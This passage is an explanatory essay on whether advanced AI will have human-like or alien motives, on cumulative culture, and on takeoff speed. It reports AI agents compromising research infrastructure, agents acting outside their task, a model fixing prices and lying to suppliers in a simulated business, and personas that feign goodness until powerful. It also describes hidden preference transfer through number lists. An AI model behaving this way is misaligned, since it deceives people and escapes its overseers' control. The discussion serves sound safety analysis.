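A network can learn to pursue goals without any human character to imitate, as AlphaZero did in chess. Marks and colleagues accept that much more reinforcement learning could produce such goals in language models, especially if developers train them for work that no human character has done, such as running hundreds of factories at once. But they argue that training will tend to reuse what a network already has, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They did not notice the persona model becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased training after pretraining.

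Pachocki is more worried. He considers choosing a good persona one of the two main methods now used to align AI, but thinks the persona may not survive further training. If developers train a model with generally good intentions hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn "to reason in a motivated way", using apparently good thoughts to justify whatever the objective requires. He believes this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

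People do this too, as when a scientist who badly wants a result finds an honest-sounding reason to discard each inconvenient measurement. So the danger Pachocki describes is that the character's reasoning may keep sounding humane while the rewards determine its conclusions, not that the character becomes inscrutable. Human-like thought would then be a poor guarantee of good conduct.

The other main method is to reward good behaviour during the same training that teaches a model to achieve goals. Pachocki says this works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had learned a rule against manipulating people more firmly than the value behind it. They followed the rule but took other actions that were clearly outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned.

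Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona model but is still pessimistic. Human text contains no real superintelligence for a model to imitate, so as training makes the Assistant more capable, the model will have to extrapolate how such a character would think about matters no person has considered. Bostock argues that people who became superintelligent would choose to do so by learning and reflecting, not by solving endless programming and mathematics problems for rewards. Even if a model starts with a decent person's values, this different route to superintelligence could change them.

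One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example to follow and would have to hope that their values survived the change. Another expected the motives a model acquires early on to persist, since nothing special happens at the moment it becomes superintelligent. The second commenter saw a more serious risk in a character that only pretends to be good and stops pretending once it has enough power, and noted that training text contains plenty of stories about slaves who revolt against their masters.

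### Whether safe AI needs human-like goals

Carlsmith accepts much of the argument for alien motives but disputes what follows from it. He agrees that if an AI cares about the long-term future and pursues its aims with extreme force, even a small flaw in those aims could make the future worthless. Yudkowsky calls an AI that people could trust to pursue its aims this way a "sovereign". Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should try to build one. Developers mostly want AI that follows instructions safely, which is possible even with many more flaws in its aims.

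In his framework, whether an AI seizes power depends on how satisfied it is with its permitted options, how averse it is to the forbidden ones, how much it fears the consequences of failing, and how much it wants the power. An accountant with access to a company's money might refrain from stealing because the salary is good, stealing is wrong, prison is unpleasant, or there is nothing the accountant wants to buy. The reason can also be unusual, and a superstition about altering ledgers would prevent theft too, as long as it covered every account.

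An AI with alien motives will do something odd in some situations. Predicting catastrophe also requires showing that the AI will meet those situations in practice and that its odd behaviour will include a grab for power. Carlsmith gives the example of image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though doctored pictures can fool them. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument that slightly wrong values lead to disaster, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong obedience does.

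The analogy is limited because a classifier doesn't search for pictures that will fool it, whereas a capable agent pursuing a goal may search for any plan that its scruples fail to rule out. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and grants that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep an AI smarter than people from seeking power. He hopes developers would have to do this only briefly, with AIs just capable enough to help make their successors safer.

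Human-like goals aren't safe either. Few people would want any one person to have unlimited power over the world, even someone with ordinary wishes. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise its profits, it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied to suppliers, as human managers have done. Marks and colleagues also worry that if people in the Assistant's position would resent doing unpaid work, a model might play the Assistant as a character who resents it and wants revenge.

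The average person may not be the best standard to aim for. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compared what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection with what a typical human would want. He thought the choice was close and said he would probably pick Claude, but he remained very worried about later systems.

### AI as humanity's descendants

Robin Hanson thinks it is a mistake to see AI as alien. His 2023 Quillette article, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, revives Moravec's idea that AIs are our offspring because they inherit our culture. Hanson thinks culture has shaped people more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years. In his view, developers are now giving AIs our tendencies towards love, laughter, art, law and liberty, and those AIs will pass them on to the AIs they build. Evolution gave us a fear of powerful strangers, but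 it also favours those who support their descendants, even very different ones, so Hanson considers it an evolutionary error to fight future AIs because they are strange.

Robin Hanson means it literally when he calls AIs our descendants. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, defines a thing's descendants as similar things that it causes to exist in the future, if they tend to do the same in turn. By this definition, a novelist whose book influences other novelists has descendants, and so does a pebble that knocks another pebble forward, though the pebble's descendant isn't very valuable. Readers objected that biologists don't use the word this way. They also said that a definition gives nobody a reason to care, because people love their children out of biology and tradition, and those feelings don't extend to AI just because the same word can cover both.

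Hanson writes that we are giving AIs tendencies to "express and value" what we do, but he doesn't address the main difficulty, that a system can learn to express a value without holding it. Human culture also includes conquest and slavery as well as liberty, so an AI could inherit much of it and still treat people badly.

His other claim depends less on what AIs feel. He expects developers and competition to make AIs think and act roughly like humans, because the AIs will have to fit into jobs and institutions designed for humans. He expects the law and the need to get along with others to then restrain them, as they restrain people. He also doubts that AIs would unite against us. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they banded together, but they don't think of themselves as a group and have few interests in common.

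Carlsmith finds this under-argued. An AI can be trained to fit into the human economy without acquiring anything like human values, just as an employee can do a job well while caring only about the pay. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws protecting people would still work once AIs held most of the power. Hanson's point about rivalry partly answers this, since AIs that competed with one another might all want courts and property rights. But they could have these among themselves and leave people out, as European colonists did when they kept contracts with one another while taking land from the people who already lived on it.

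Hanson also replies that human values will change enormously even if we never build advanced AI. Our values would have shocked many ancient Greeks, and he doesn't think better reasoning was the main cause of the change. Carlsmith answers that we have reason to worry about our descendants too if their values would horrify us even after careful reflection. If Aristotle had come to see that slavery was wrong, he could have welcomed a future without it. An AI with values as far from ours as ours are from Aristotle's might be no stranger than our distant descendants, but that is reassuring only if we could come to accept the values of either.

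## Whether human ability comes from brains or from accumulated culture

Hanson's confidence that AIs will fit into human institutions comes from his view of why people are so much more powerful than chimpanzees. One explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent. If human power comes mainly from culture, an AI has to acquire and extend that knowledge and skill piece by piece, probably alongside everyone else. If human power comes from a compact general ability in the brain, a machine with more of that ability might soon surpass what culture has accumulated and no longer think in human ways.

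### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so fast that a single project overtakes the rest of the world.

Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that fill it. In a hospital, the architecture might be the division into departments, while the content would include everything the staff know about drugs and diseases. He thought content mattered far more, and his argument ran roughly as follows:

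1. A system that does well at a wide range of tasks needs a great many good parts.
2. Most parts get better through small improvements by a large community of builders and users.
3. Builders who follow common standards can use one another's improvements.
4. So groups that share will usually beat a loner who starts from scratch, and no project will get vastly ahead.

Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a few early insights could give a small team a runaway lead, this team should have had one. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He concluded that useful tools also need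 thousands of small insights.

Yudkowsky thought the example missed the point, because a computer mouse doesn't change its user's brain, whereas an AI could redesign the system that does the thinking. He also doubted that AIs would share much knowledge. If two AIs each formed their own concept of an apple on first seeing one, he argued, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages, and relearning everything would be easier for each than importing the other's knowledge. Hanson replied that this described academic visionaries, but that commercial developers try hard to match standards.

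Near the end, Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought even this was nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world. In AI research, he had seen only endless variations on a few recycled architectures.

Language models have since proved Hanson and Yudkowsky each partly right. Hanson said that an AI would need to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and pretraining provides this. But he expected people to organise and supply much of the content, and he admired Cyc, a project that wrote common-sense facts into a computer by hand. He called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Developers now feed raw text into a fairly simple architecture, and the network extracts the content. Yudkowsky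 had wanted researchers to understand intelligence before building it, and saw neural networks as a way of avoiding that work.

According to Dai and Crowley's short online history of the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson added another post in 2014. In that post, written just after he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson asked how one project could out-innovate everyone else combined. He argued that if better software makes it easier to write software, that helps people outside the project too. He compared Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

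The comparison works well as long as knowledge leaks. A project could try to keep its discoveries secret, but Hanson pointed out that it would then give up the revenue it needed to grow. AI companies can partly avoid this tradeoff because they can sell access to a model without revealing how they made it.

### The short step from ape to human

Yudkowsky drew his evidence for a compact general ability from evolution. In his post *Surprised by Brains*, two observers who have never seen an intelligent being argue about the first hominids. One of them, the Skeptic, says that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, so chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Skeptic also appeals to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which a trader gains even from a partner who is worse at everything.

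Suppose a hominid can make ten tools or gather ten baskets of fruit in a day, and a chimpanzee can make one tool or gather five baskets. The hominid gives the chimpanzee two tools for five baskets. The tools took a fifth of a day to make and the fruit would have taken half a day to gather, so the hominid saves three tenths of a day, and the chimpanzee gets two days' worth of tools for one day's gathering. But if the hominid needs half a day to explain the deal, there will be no trade. The Believer in the dialogue makes the same point about ideas, which take more effort to explain to a chimpanzee than anything it can give back is worth. Superintelligent AIs might find the same when explaining ideas to humans.

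Yudkowsky didn't offer the dialogue as proof. In *Hard takeoff* he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. The suggestion is only light because the human and chimpanzee lines separated millions of years ago, which left time for many changes.

A commenter on *Surprised by Brains* offered a different explanation for why the chimpanzees fell behind. Species can't exchange useful genes, so whatever improved the hominid brain could spread only as hominids themselves spread. People can copy innovations or learn about them by talking, which limits how far ahead the first inventor gets. On this account, whether AI would leave people behind depends on whether people could adopt its improvements. A reply in the same discussion likened the barrier between people and AI to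 the one between species, because a person can't install an improved cortex, even if AIs freely trade such improvements among themselves.

Another objection is that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to accumulate culture. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* attributes this view to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and describes a thought experiment in which breeders select chimpanzees for simple forms of culture for 100,000 years, much less time than separates chimpanzees from humans. If the chimpanzees became much better at culture, the gap between apes and people would exist mostly because evolution hadn't selected for it. AI developers try to make every model useful, so they would be unlikely to leave such a gap and then suddenly cross it. If the chimpanzees barely changed, a real threshold would be more likely.

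Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the jump in human ability to a change in how much learning survives from one generation to the next. An animal's brain goes through billions of learning steps, and nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Evolution keeps only a slight change in how common different genes are. Once our ancestors began to teach one another, some of the learning survived. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives Pope's estimate that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the culture, a billion learning steps still pass on the equivalent of 100,000, compared with one step for evolution.

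Developers don't discard a model's learning after each step of training, so Pope sees no similar obstacle whose removal would cause a sudden jump in AI ability. This argument is convincing about training but less so about use, because a model that forgets each conversation loses most of what it worked out there. If millions of copies began to pool what they learned in use, the effect might resemble the arrival of culture.

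### What people can do without their culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case that human ability comes from accumulated culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He looks, in part, at what happens to capable people in places where they lack local knowledge.

Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 with 129 men and two ships to find a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and every man died. The Netsilik Inuit had long raised families in the same area, hunting seals through holes in the ice, building snow houses and sewing warm clothes from caribou skins. Franklin's men had more than a thousand books aboard, but they didn't learn from them how to live as the Netsilik did.

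The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek, Australia, in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began to make their own. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that made it safer, but the explorers didn't follow all of them. They ate large amounts and kept getting weaker. Both men died, while their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha.

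Franklin's men are a doubtful test of human intelligence because they were weak from illness and too numerous for the local game to feed. The nardoo case is a better test because nothing about the plant reveals the enzyme, and explorers were unlikely to work out the procedure in the months they had. The Yandruwandha could not have known the chemistry either, but they had inherited a procedure that worked.

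Whole societies can also lose skills. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew most. The survivors could no longer make kayaks and bows, and nobody reinvented them for about forty years. Then Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. The survivors had the same brains as their grandparents, so brains alone can't explain why the community lost and regained these skills.

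### Population and the complexity of tools

Henrich proposed a simple model of such losses in 2004. Everyone in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, but the attempts vary, with a spread β, and now and then a learner does better than the teacher. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

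The term with ln N is there because the best of many attempts tends to be better than the best of a few. (The 0.577 comes from the shape of the distribution Henrich assumed.) Skill holds steady when the expression is zero, which happens at

N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is six times β, a group needs about 230 people to keep a skill at its present level. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, it needs about 1,670. A group that shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 therefore keeps the easier skill, but the harder one declines.

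Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians later gave up bone tools and fishing. Other researchers dispute his explanation, since people may stop fishing when another food source is better.

In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, and Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. The Trobriand Islands were one clear exception. They had 8,000 people and plenty of contact with their neighbours but only 19 kinds of tool, fewer than Tikopia, which had 1,500 people. Mark Collard and colleagues have found that among hunter-gatherers the riskiness of the environment often predicts tool complexity better than population size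 does, and in 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence for an effect of population size was weak in general.

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people copy and improve virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Larger groups were better at keeping the net, the more complicated design, from deteriorating. This result supports the mechanism but can't show how much of human history it explains.

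### Whether most intelligence lies outside the brain

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, turned evidence of this kind into an argument against sudden superintelligence in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In outline:

1. A brain can do little without a body, an upbringing and an environment that suit it.
2. Most people with extremely high IQs don't solve extremely hard problems, so something other than brainpower must usually be the limit.
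3. Much of what people think with, including language, numbers and books, lies outside any individual brain.
4. No individual has designed a mind greater than their own. Civilisation as a whole improves its abilities, and does so gradually.
5. So a better artificial brain would be one more contributor to that process, and would soon run into some other limit.

The IQ comparison is weak evidence about superintelligence, because it covers only the narrow range of human brains. Comparing humans with apes covers a wider range. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Over nine months, Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but did not learn to talk. Later attempts taught some apes to use signs or symbols, but no ape has acquired more than a small part of human culture. Brains must therefore matter a great deal,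 even if people get most of what they know from culture.

Donald's barking suggests that human brains are unusually good at learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better on tests of learning from others. Henrich argues that few species accumulate much culture because a large brain is worth its drawbacks only if there is plenty of know-how to learn, and know-how builds up only among animals that are already good at learning it. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records Hanson's similar view that language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain, without a new architecture.

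If humans are special because they can accumulate culture, our ancestors could cross that threshold only once. A species that kept almost no knowledge and starts to keep some will pull away from all the others, while a species that already keeps knowledge gains much less from keeping it slightly better. On this view, an AI somewhat better than people at accumulating culture would join the human economy and speed it up, but it would not be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

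Much of what slows human culture is biological. People need about twenty years to learn what is already known in their field, then forget, age and die. They speak only a few words a second, and they have to divide the work because each person can learn only a small part of it. These limits don't apply to AI in the same way, so it might be considerably better than humans.

Yudkowsky also thinks that having more people is a poor substitute for having better brains. *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper on intelligence explosions, cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves. In *Hard takeoff* Yudkowsky argued that if splitting thought among several brains were more efficient, evolution would have given us four chimpanzee heads that argued with one another. A reader objected that evolution had no smooth path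 to four heads. The chess game is also limited evidence, because it tested only how well a crowd could pool its judgement by voting over a few months. Culture's advantage is that later players can study earlier games, and Kasparov had studied thousands.

Language models weaken Chollet's conclusion more directly. He was right that a mind needs civilisation's accumulated knowledge, but a model acquires much of it in a single pretraining run. It still lacks what people never wrote down. The Yandruwandha taught one another to prepare nardoo by demonstration, and people still learn much of surgery, cooking and laboratory work this way. A model also has to add to civilisation's knowledge, and for much of that it will need experiments and people's cooperation, as human researchers do.

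Researchers often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which is some evidence that the state of knowledge matters more than the individual discoverer. Guilbeault and colleagues report that mapping the publications around a scientific community makes it possible to predict which papers will appear as near-simultaneous "twins". They conclude that the surrounding culture constrains where individual minds search.

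### Variation, transmission and selection among machines

AIs might also accumulate a culture of their own. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others. Culture evolves if it has variation (different versions exist), transmission (learners copy them) and selection (some versions spread more than others). Machines already affected all three in 2023. AlphaGo produced new moves, chatbots passed on human knowledge, and recommendation systems influenced which books and songs people found. After AlphaGo, Go players began to invent moves unlike both the old human ones and the machine's.

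People are still among the learners in those examples, whereas a fuller machine culture would need AIs to learn from one another. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each picked a letter from a list and scored if their letters matched. No agent could see the whole group, yet the groups settled on shared conventions. Some letters became the convention more often than chance would predict, even where single agents had shown no preference, so the bias arose from the interaction. Small groups of committed agents could also overturn an established convention. The experiment shows that AIs can form conventions nobody gave them, though letters of the alphabet are hardly alien and people behave similarly in such games.

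Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the term "machine culture" differently in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. They gave eight psychological tasks to American and Chinese AI systems, including GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, in English and in Chinese. They repeated each combination 100 times, for 3,200 observations. One task was to choose which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together. Americans tend to pair the animals, while East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky. If models simply inherited the culture of their makers or of the language in use, their answers should have followed these patterns.

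The American systems frequently gave answers typical of East Asia, and English prompts sometimes drew more attention to context than Chinese ones. On some questions about emotion, the answers were consistently cheerful and didn't vary at all, which Hu and colleagues attribute to training on human feedback. The study included too few systems from each country to show much about national differences. No AI in the study learned from another, so by Brinkmann and colleagues' definition, the unusual mixture of human habits it found doesn't count as new culture. The lack of variation still matters, because selection can't occur if every agent gives the same answer.

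Software can copy a model exactly, which makes α and β both zero in Henrich's formula, so a skill neither declines nor improves, however many copies there are. To accumulate anything, AIs need a source of variation, such as different tasks or experiments, and a way to tell which variants are better.

### Whether copying between AIs would stay tied to human language

Everything in human culture has had to pass through speech, writing or demonstration, so a skill that nobody could teach was lost when its owner died. This is one reason people can usually learn what other people know. Machines need not share this limit. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that AI could help pass on "less compressed knowledge", meaning knowledge that nobody has reduced to a rule simple enough to teach.

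An experiment from 2025 shows that a message may carry a preference that no person could find by reading it. Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, then had it write long lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

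The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different starting networks. This fits Yudkowsky's remark about the apple, since separately trained systems may represent the same thing in ways that the others can't read directly. AIs from different companies have all learned human language, so they have a practical reason to keep using it. Copies of one model have less reason to, because they could exchange internal states or training updates. People might then never see an explanation, because none of the copies needed one. More machine culture may therefore stay readable to people in a world with many competing AI systems than in a world with one.

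Even text can drift, as it did in earlier experiments that rewarded agents only for completing a task. Repeated copying can also reduce a culture's variety. If a phrase appears in one in a thousand of a model's texts, and a new model learns from 1,000 of those texts, the chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the new model can't pass it on. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on one another's output over several generations lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense. Later work found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this. Human writing is therefore useful to AIs as a source of variety, at least until they can get enough from their own experiments.

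How ideas are selected may matter more than the medium that carries them. While people decide which models to use and which results to publish, ideas that people can understand have an advantage. Brinkmann and colleagues raise the possibility that models learning from machine-made content could become the main driver of cultural evolution. An idea would then spread because other AIs could use it, whether or not a person ever learned it. Something close to this already happens with Lean proofs. People designed the Lean language and can read any line of it, but when Axiom extended Alpöge's method, it built on a proof that nobody had read in full.

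## What continuity with human culture implies for the speed of takeoff

Even if AIs have to add to human knowledge piece by piece, as Hanson expects, they won't necessarily improve at something like a human pace. How an AI thinks and how quickly it improves are separate questions, and people have defended every combination of answers. Hanson expects familiar AI and gradual progress. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in 2023 that an AI that works like a human mind would improve fast. Byrnes expects a sudden jump to a kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating people (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). Pachocki regards AI as alien but expects progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" (quoted in Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

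| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI continuous with human thought | Benson-Tilsen: developers can copy and enlarge a mind like ours as soon as they have one | Hanson: AIs inherit human culture and share their improvements with everyone else |
| Alien AI | Byrnes: AI that learns from scratch goes from useless to superhuman in two years or less | Pachocki: developers have to wait until they can monitor minds they don't understand |

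The table simplifies these positions. Byrnes expects the AI to resemble the brain in how it learns and to be strange mainly in its goals. Benson-Tilsen thinks takeoff will probably be fast in any case, but finds the argument clearer for human-like AI. Pachocki describes a slowdown that people would have to choose or governments would have to impose.

### Steps that rivals can match

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". His argument is roughly this:

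1. Many groups compete to build useful AI.
2. Before anyone can build an AI that does something extremely well, somebody can usually build one that does it a little worse.
3. The weaker AI is already valuable, so people build it and put it to work.
4. So the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AIs have already transformed, and its makers will be only slightly ahead of their rivals.

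Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At a growth rate of 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

A comment in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, shows that a takeoff can count as slow even if AI output triples every year, because the measure is total output. Suppose AI can replace human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output. That nearly doubled the total, and ordinary human growth supplied the rest. The takeoff is slow because total output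 doubled over four years before it first doubled within one.

If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from 12.5% to 125% of human output. Before that year, AI had added only an eighth to the total, so output had not doubled over four years, and the takeoff counts as fast. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output growing about threefold per year. The commenter put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% when writing the original post and later raised it to 40–50%.

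Christiano's argument doesn't require AI to think like a person. But continuity helps with the last step, since rivals can match an advance more easily if they understand it. After OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, other researchers found simpler proofs within days. An advance that only one company's models could understand would take longer to reproduce. However, a rival doesn't need to understand a model to steal the file that contains it.

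The need for new data may also slow takeoff. *LLMs may find it hard to FOOM* argues that making a language model much more intelligent in general requires new data comparable in size to its pretraining data, so a model that redesigned its own software would still have to find or produce a vast amount of good text. The post presents this requirement as a widespread observation, not a proven fact, and suggests that superhuman ability in a narrow field is much easier to reach. AlphaProof, for example, worked in a field where a computer could check every proof it tried. Good new material is harder to produce in fields where it can't be checked so easily.

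### How much human review slows research

People could also slow AI research by taking part in it. Suppose a share h of the work needs human time, and AI does the rest s times faster than before. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes h + (1 − h)/s, so the speedup is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If a project used to take people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of that work 100 times faster, AI's part takes 0.9 days. People still have to do the other 10 days of work, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. If people have to do only one day of the work, the project takes just under two days, which is about 50 times faster.

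In the first of these cases, better AI would hardly help. An AI that worked 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would raise the speedup only from 9.2 to 9.9, and no AI could raise it above 10. Cutting the human work from 10 days to 5 would raise it to about 17. Developers in a race therefore have a strong reason to leave people out, and once no people are involved, research goes the full 100 times faster.

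OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of the company's own work, describes the same effect. As AI takes over more tasks, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and hold back progress. In the example, people's 10 days of work go from 10% of the project to 92%. A month-long experiment also takes a month even if an AI designed it, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit.

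This formula also shows a weakness in the idea that continuity slows takeoff. Suppose people spend their 10 days understanding the AI's results and deciding whether to approve them. If the results became so unfamiliar that this took 40 days, the project would last 40.9 days and the speedup would fall to 2.4. So as long as people insist on understanding the work, alien AI leads to slower progress than familiar AI. Continuity slows takeoff only compared with a world where people stop trying to understand the work and let the AI continue alone.

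Lean can verify a mathematical proof before people understand it, and Tao expects the slower work of digesting proofs to fall further behind. AI research has no equivalent of Lean. A new training method might pass every test and still give a model a flaw that appears only later, so skipping human review is riskier in AI research than in mathematics, even though the competitive pressure to skip it is greater.

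Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that people can still stop some of this work, but that research as a whole is hard to slow. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models received 17.2% more, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

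### The argument that human-like AI would be fast

Benson-Tilsen's argument reverses the usual association between familiar AI and gradual progress. It takes the form of a dilemma:

1. An AI that can do almost everything a competent person can will either work internally much as people do, or not.
2. If it does, developers can easily make it far more capable, so takeoff will be fast.
3. If it doesn't, people can't use their familiarity with human minds to understand what it is trying to do, so it will be hard to align.
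4. So people will face a fast takeoff or an AI that is hard to align.

In this argument, an AI works like a human if it shares most of the underlying processes that give people their abilities, which nobody yet understands very well. Whether it gets angry or is slow at arithmetic doesn't matter. Benson-Tilsen accepts that an AI could also work like a human in some ways and not in others.

The case for a fast takeoff starts from the limits on human minds. The skull limits the brain's size, and an expert's skill is lost when the expert dies. Developers could give a software mind more room for ideas, let it draw on every relevant thought that any of its copies has had, and reproduce a great mathematician's habits of thought in ten thousand minds. If any two ideas might combine usefully, the possibilities grow faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.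 A mind that didn't age could also learn from questions that take a career to answer, such as which line of research is worth pursuing.

Most of those 4,950 pairs would be worthless, though, and finding the good ones might take experiments. Copies of one mind would also tend to share its blind spots. A more basic objection is that developers can copy and enlarge any program, whether or not it thinks like a person. Language models ran in huge numbers and had been trained on more text than any scholar has read well before they could do a researcher's job. This fits Christiano's view that an AI's speed, size and ease of copying can make up for its weaknesses before it reaches human level, leaving no large unused advantage when it gets there.

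The other half of the dilemma relies on how people understand one another. Someone who sees a neighbour reach for a coffee cup knows roughly what will happen next, because cups mean much the same to both of them. If a mind lacked this shared background, people could predict its behaviour only from a record of what it had done. Such a record is a poor guide to new situations, and an AI that is becoming much more powerful will meet many of them.

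Benson-Tilsen suggests some possible exceptions, including proof, law and negotiation, where rules constrain behaviour regardless of what produces it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example, since Lean would have accepted it whoever wrote it. No program can check an AI's goals in the same way. But human-like minds aren't easy to align either, as con artists show. A person's past conduct is also a poor guide to what they would do with unlimited power.

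The difficulty of aligning an AI doesn't determine the speed of takeoff, because developers could wait until they had solved the problem, as Pachocki hopes, or carry on without solving it. Current models mix familiar and strange traits. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds numbers by an unusual method but describes the one taught in schools when explaining its answer. People might therefore face systems familiar enough to absorb human culture and spread quickly through the economy, but strange enough to be hard to align.

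### When research speeds itself up

Recursive self-improvement leads to a fast takeoff only if each advance makes the next one sufficiently easier. Suppose AI does all the research, and let E be the total research effort so far. Suppose also that capability grows in proportion to Eʳ, and that the pace of research is proportional to capability. Each doubling of E then takes

2^(1−r)

times as long as the one before. This is because each doubling needs twice as much new research as the last, while the AI doing it is 2ʳ times as capable, so the time changes by a factor of 2/2ʳ.

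If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and an infinite series of doublings would finish in about 41 months. Some physical limit would stop the doublings before then, but the last stages would still be a very fast takeoff.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 14.8, 18.2 and 22.4 months, and the tenth takes about six and a half years. The AI keeps improving and helping with research, but there is no intelligence explosion. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

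This holds whether or not the AI's thinking is alien. If r were above 1, an AI would improve explosively even if it used only ideas from human textbooks, and if r were below 1, its improvement would slow down even if nobody could follow its ideas. But the kind of thinking could affect r itself. For example, if the ideas that people find natural were running out, an AI that could use unfamiliar ones might have a higher r. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower r for either kind of AI.

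Human review can stop research from accelerating even when r is high. If people always do a fixed share h of the work, the speedup can't exceed 1/h. Research then settles at a constant pace, and each doubling of E takes twice as long as the last.

Gradual progress can still be very fast. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps from one millimetre to the next, but which nobody would want to ski down. The post explains a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He predicted that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

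### A break with imitation

Byrnes thinks people are wrong to extend the record of language models into the future, because he expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI. In outline:

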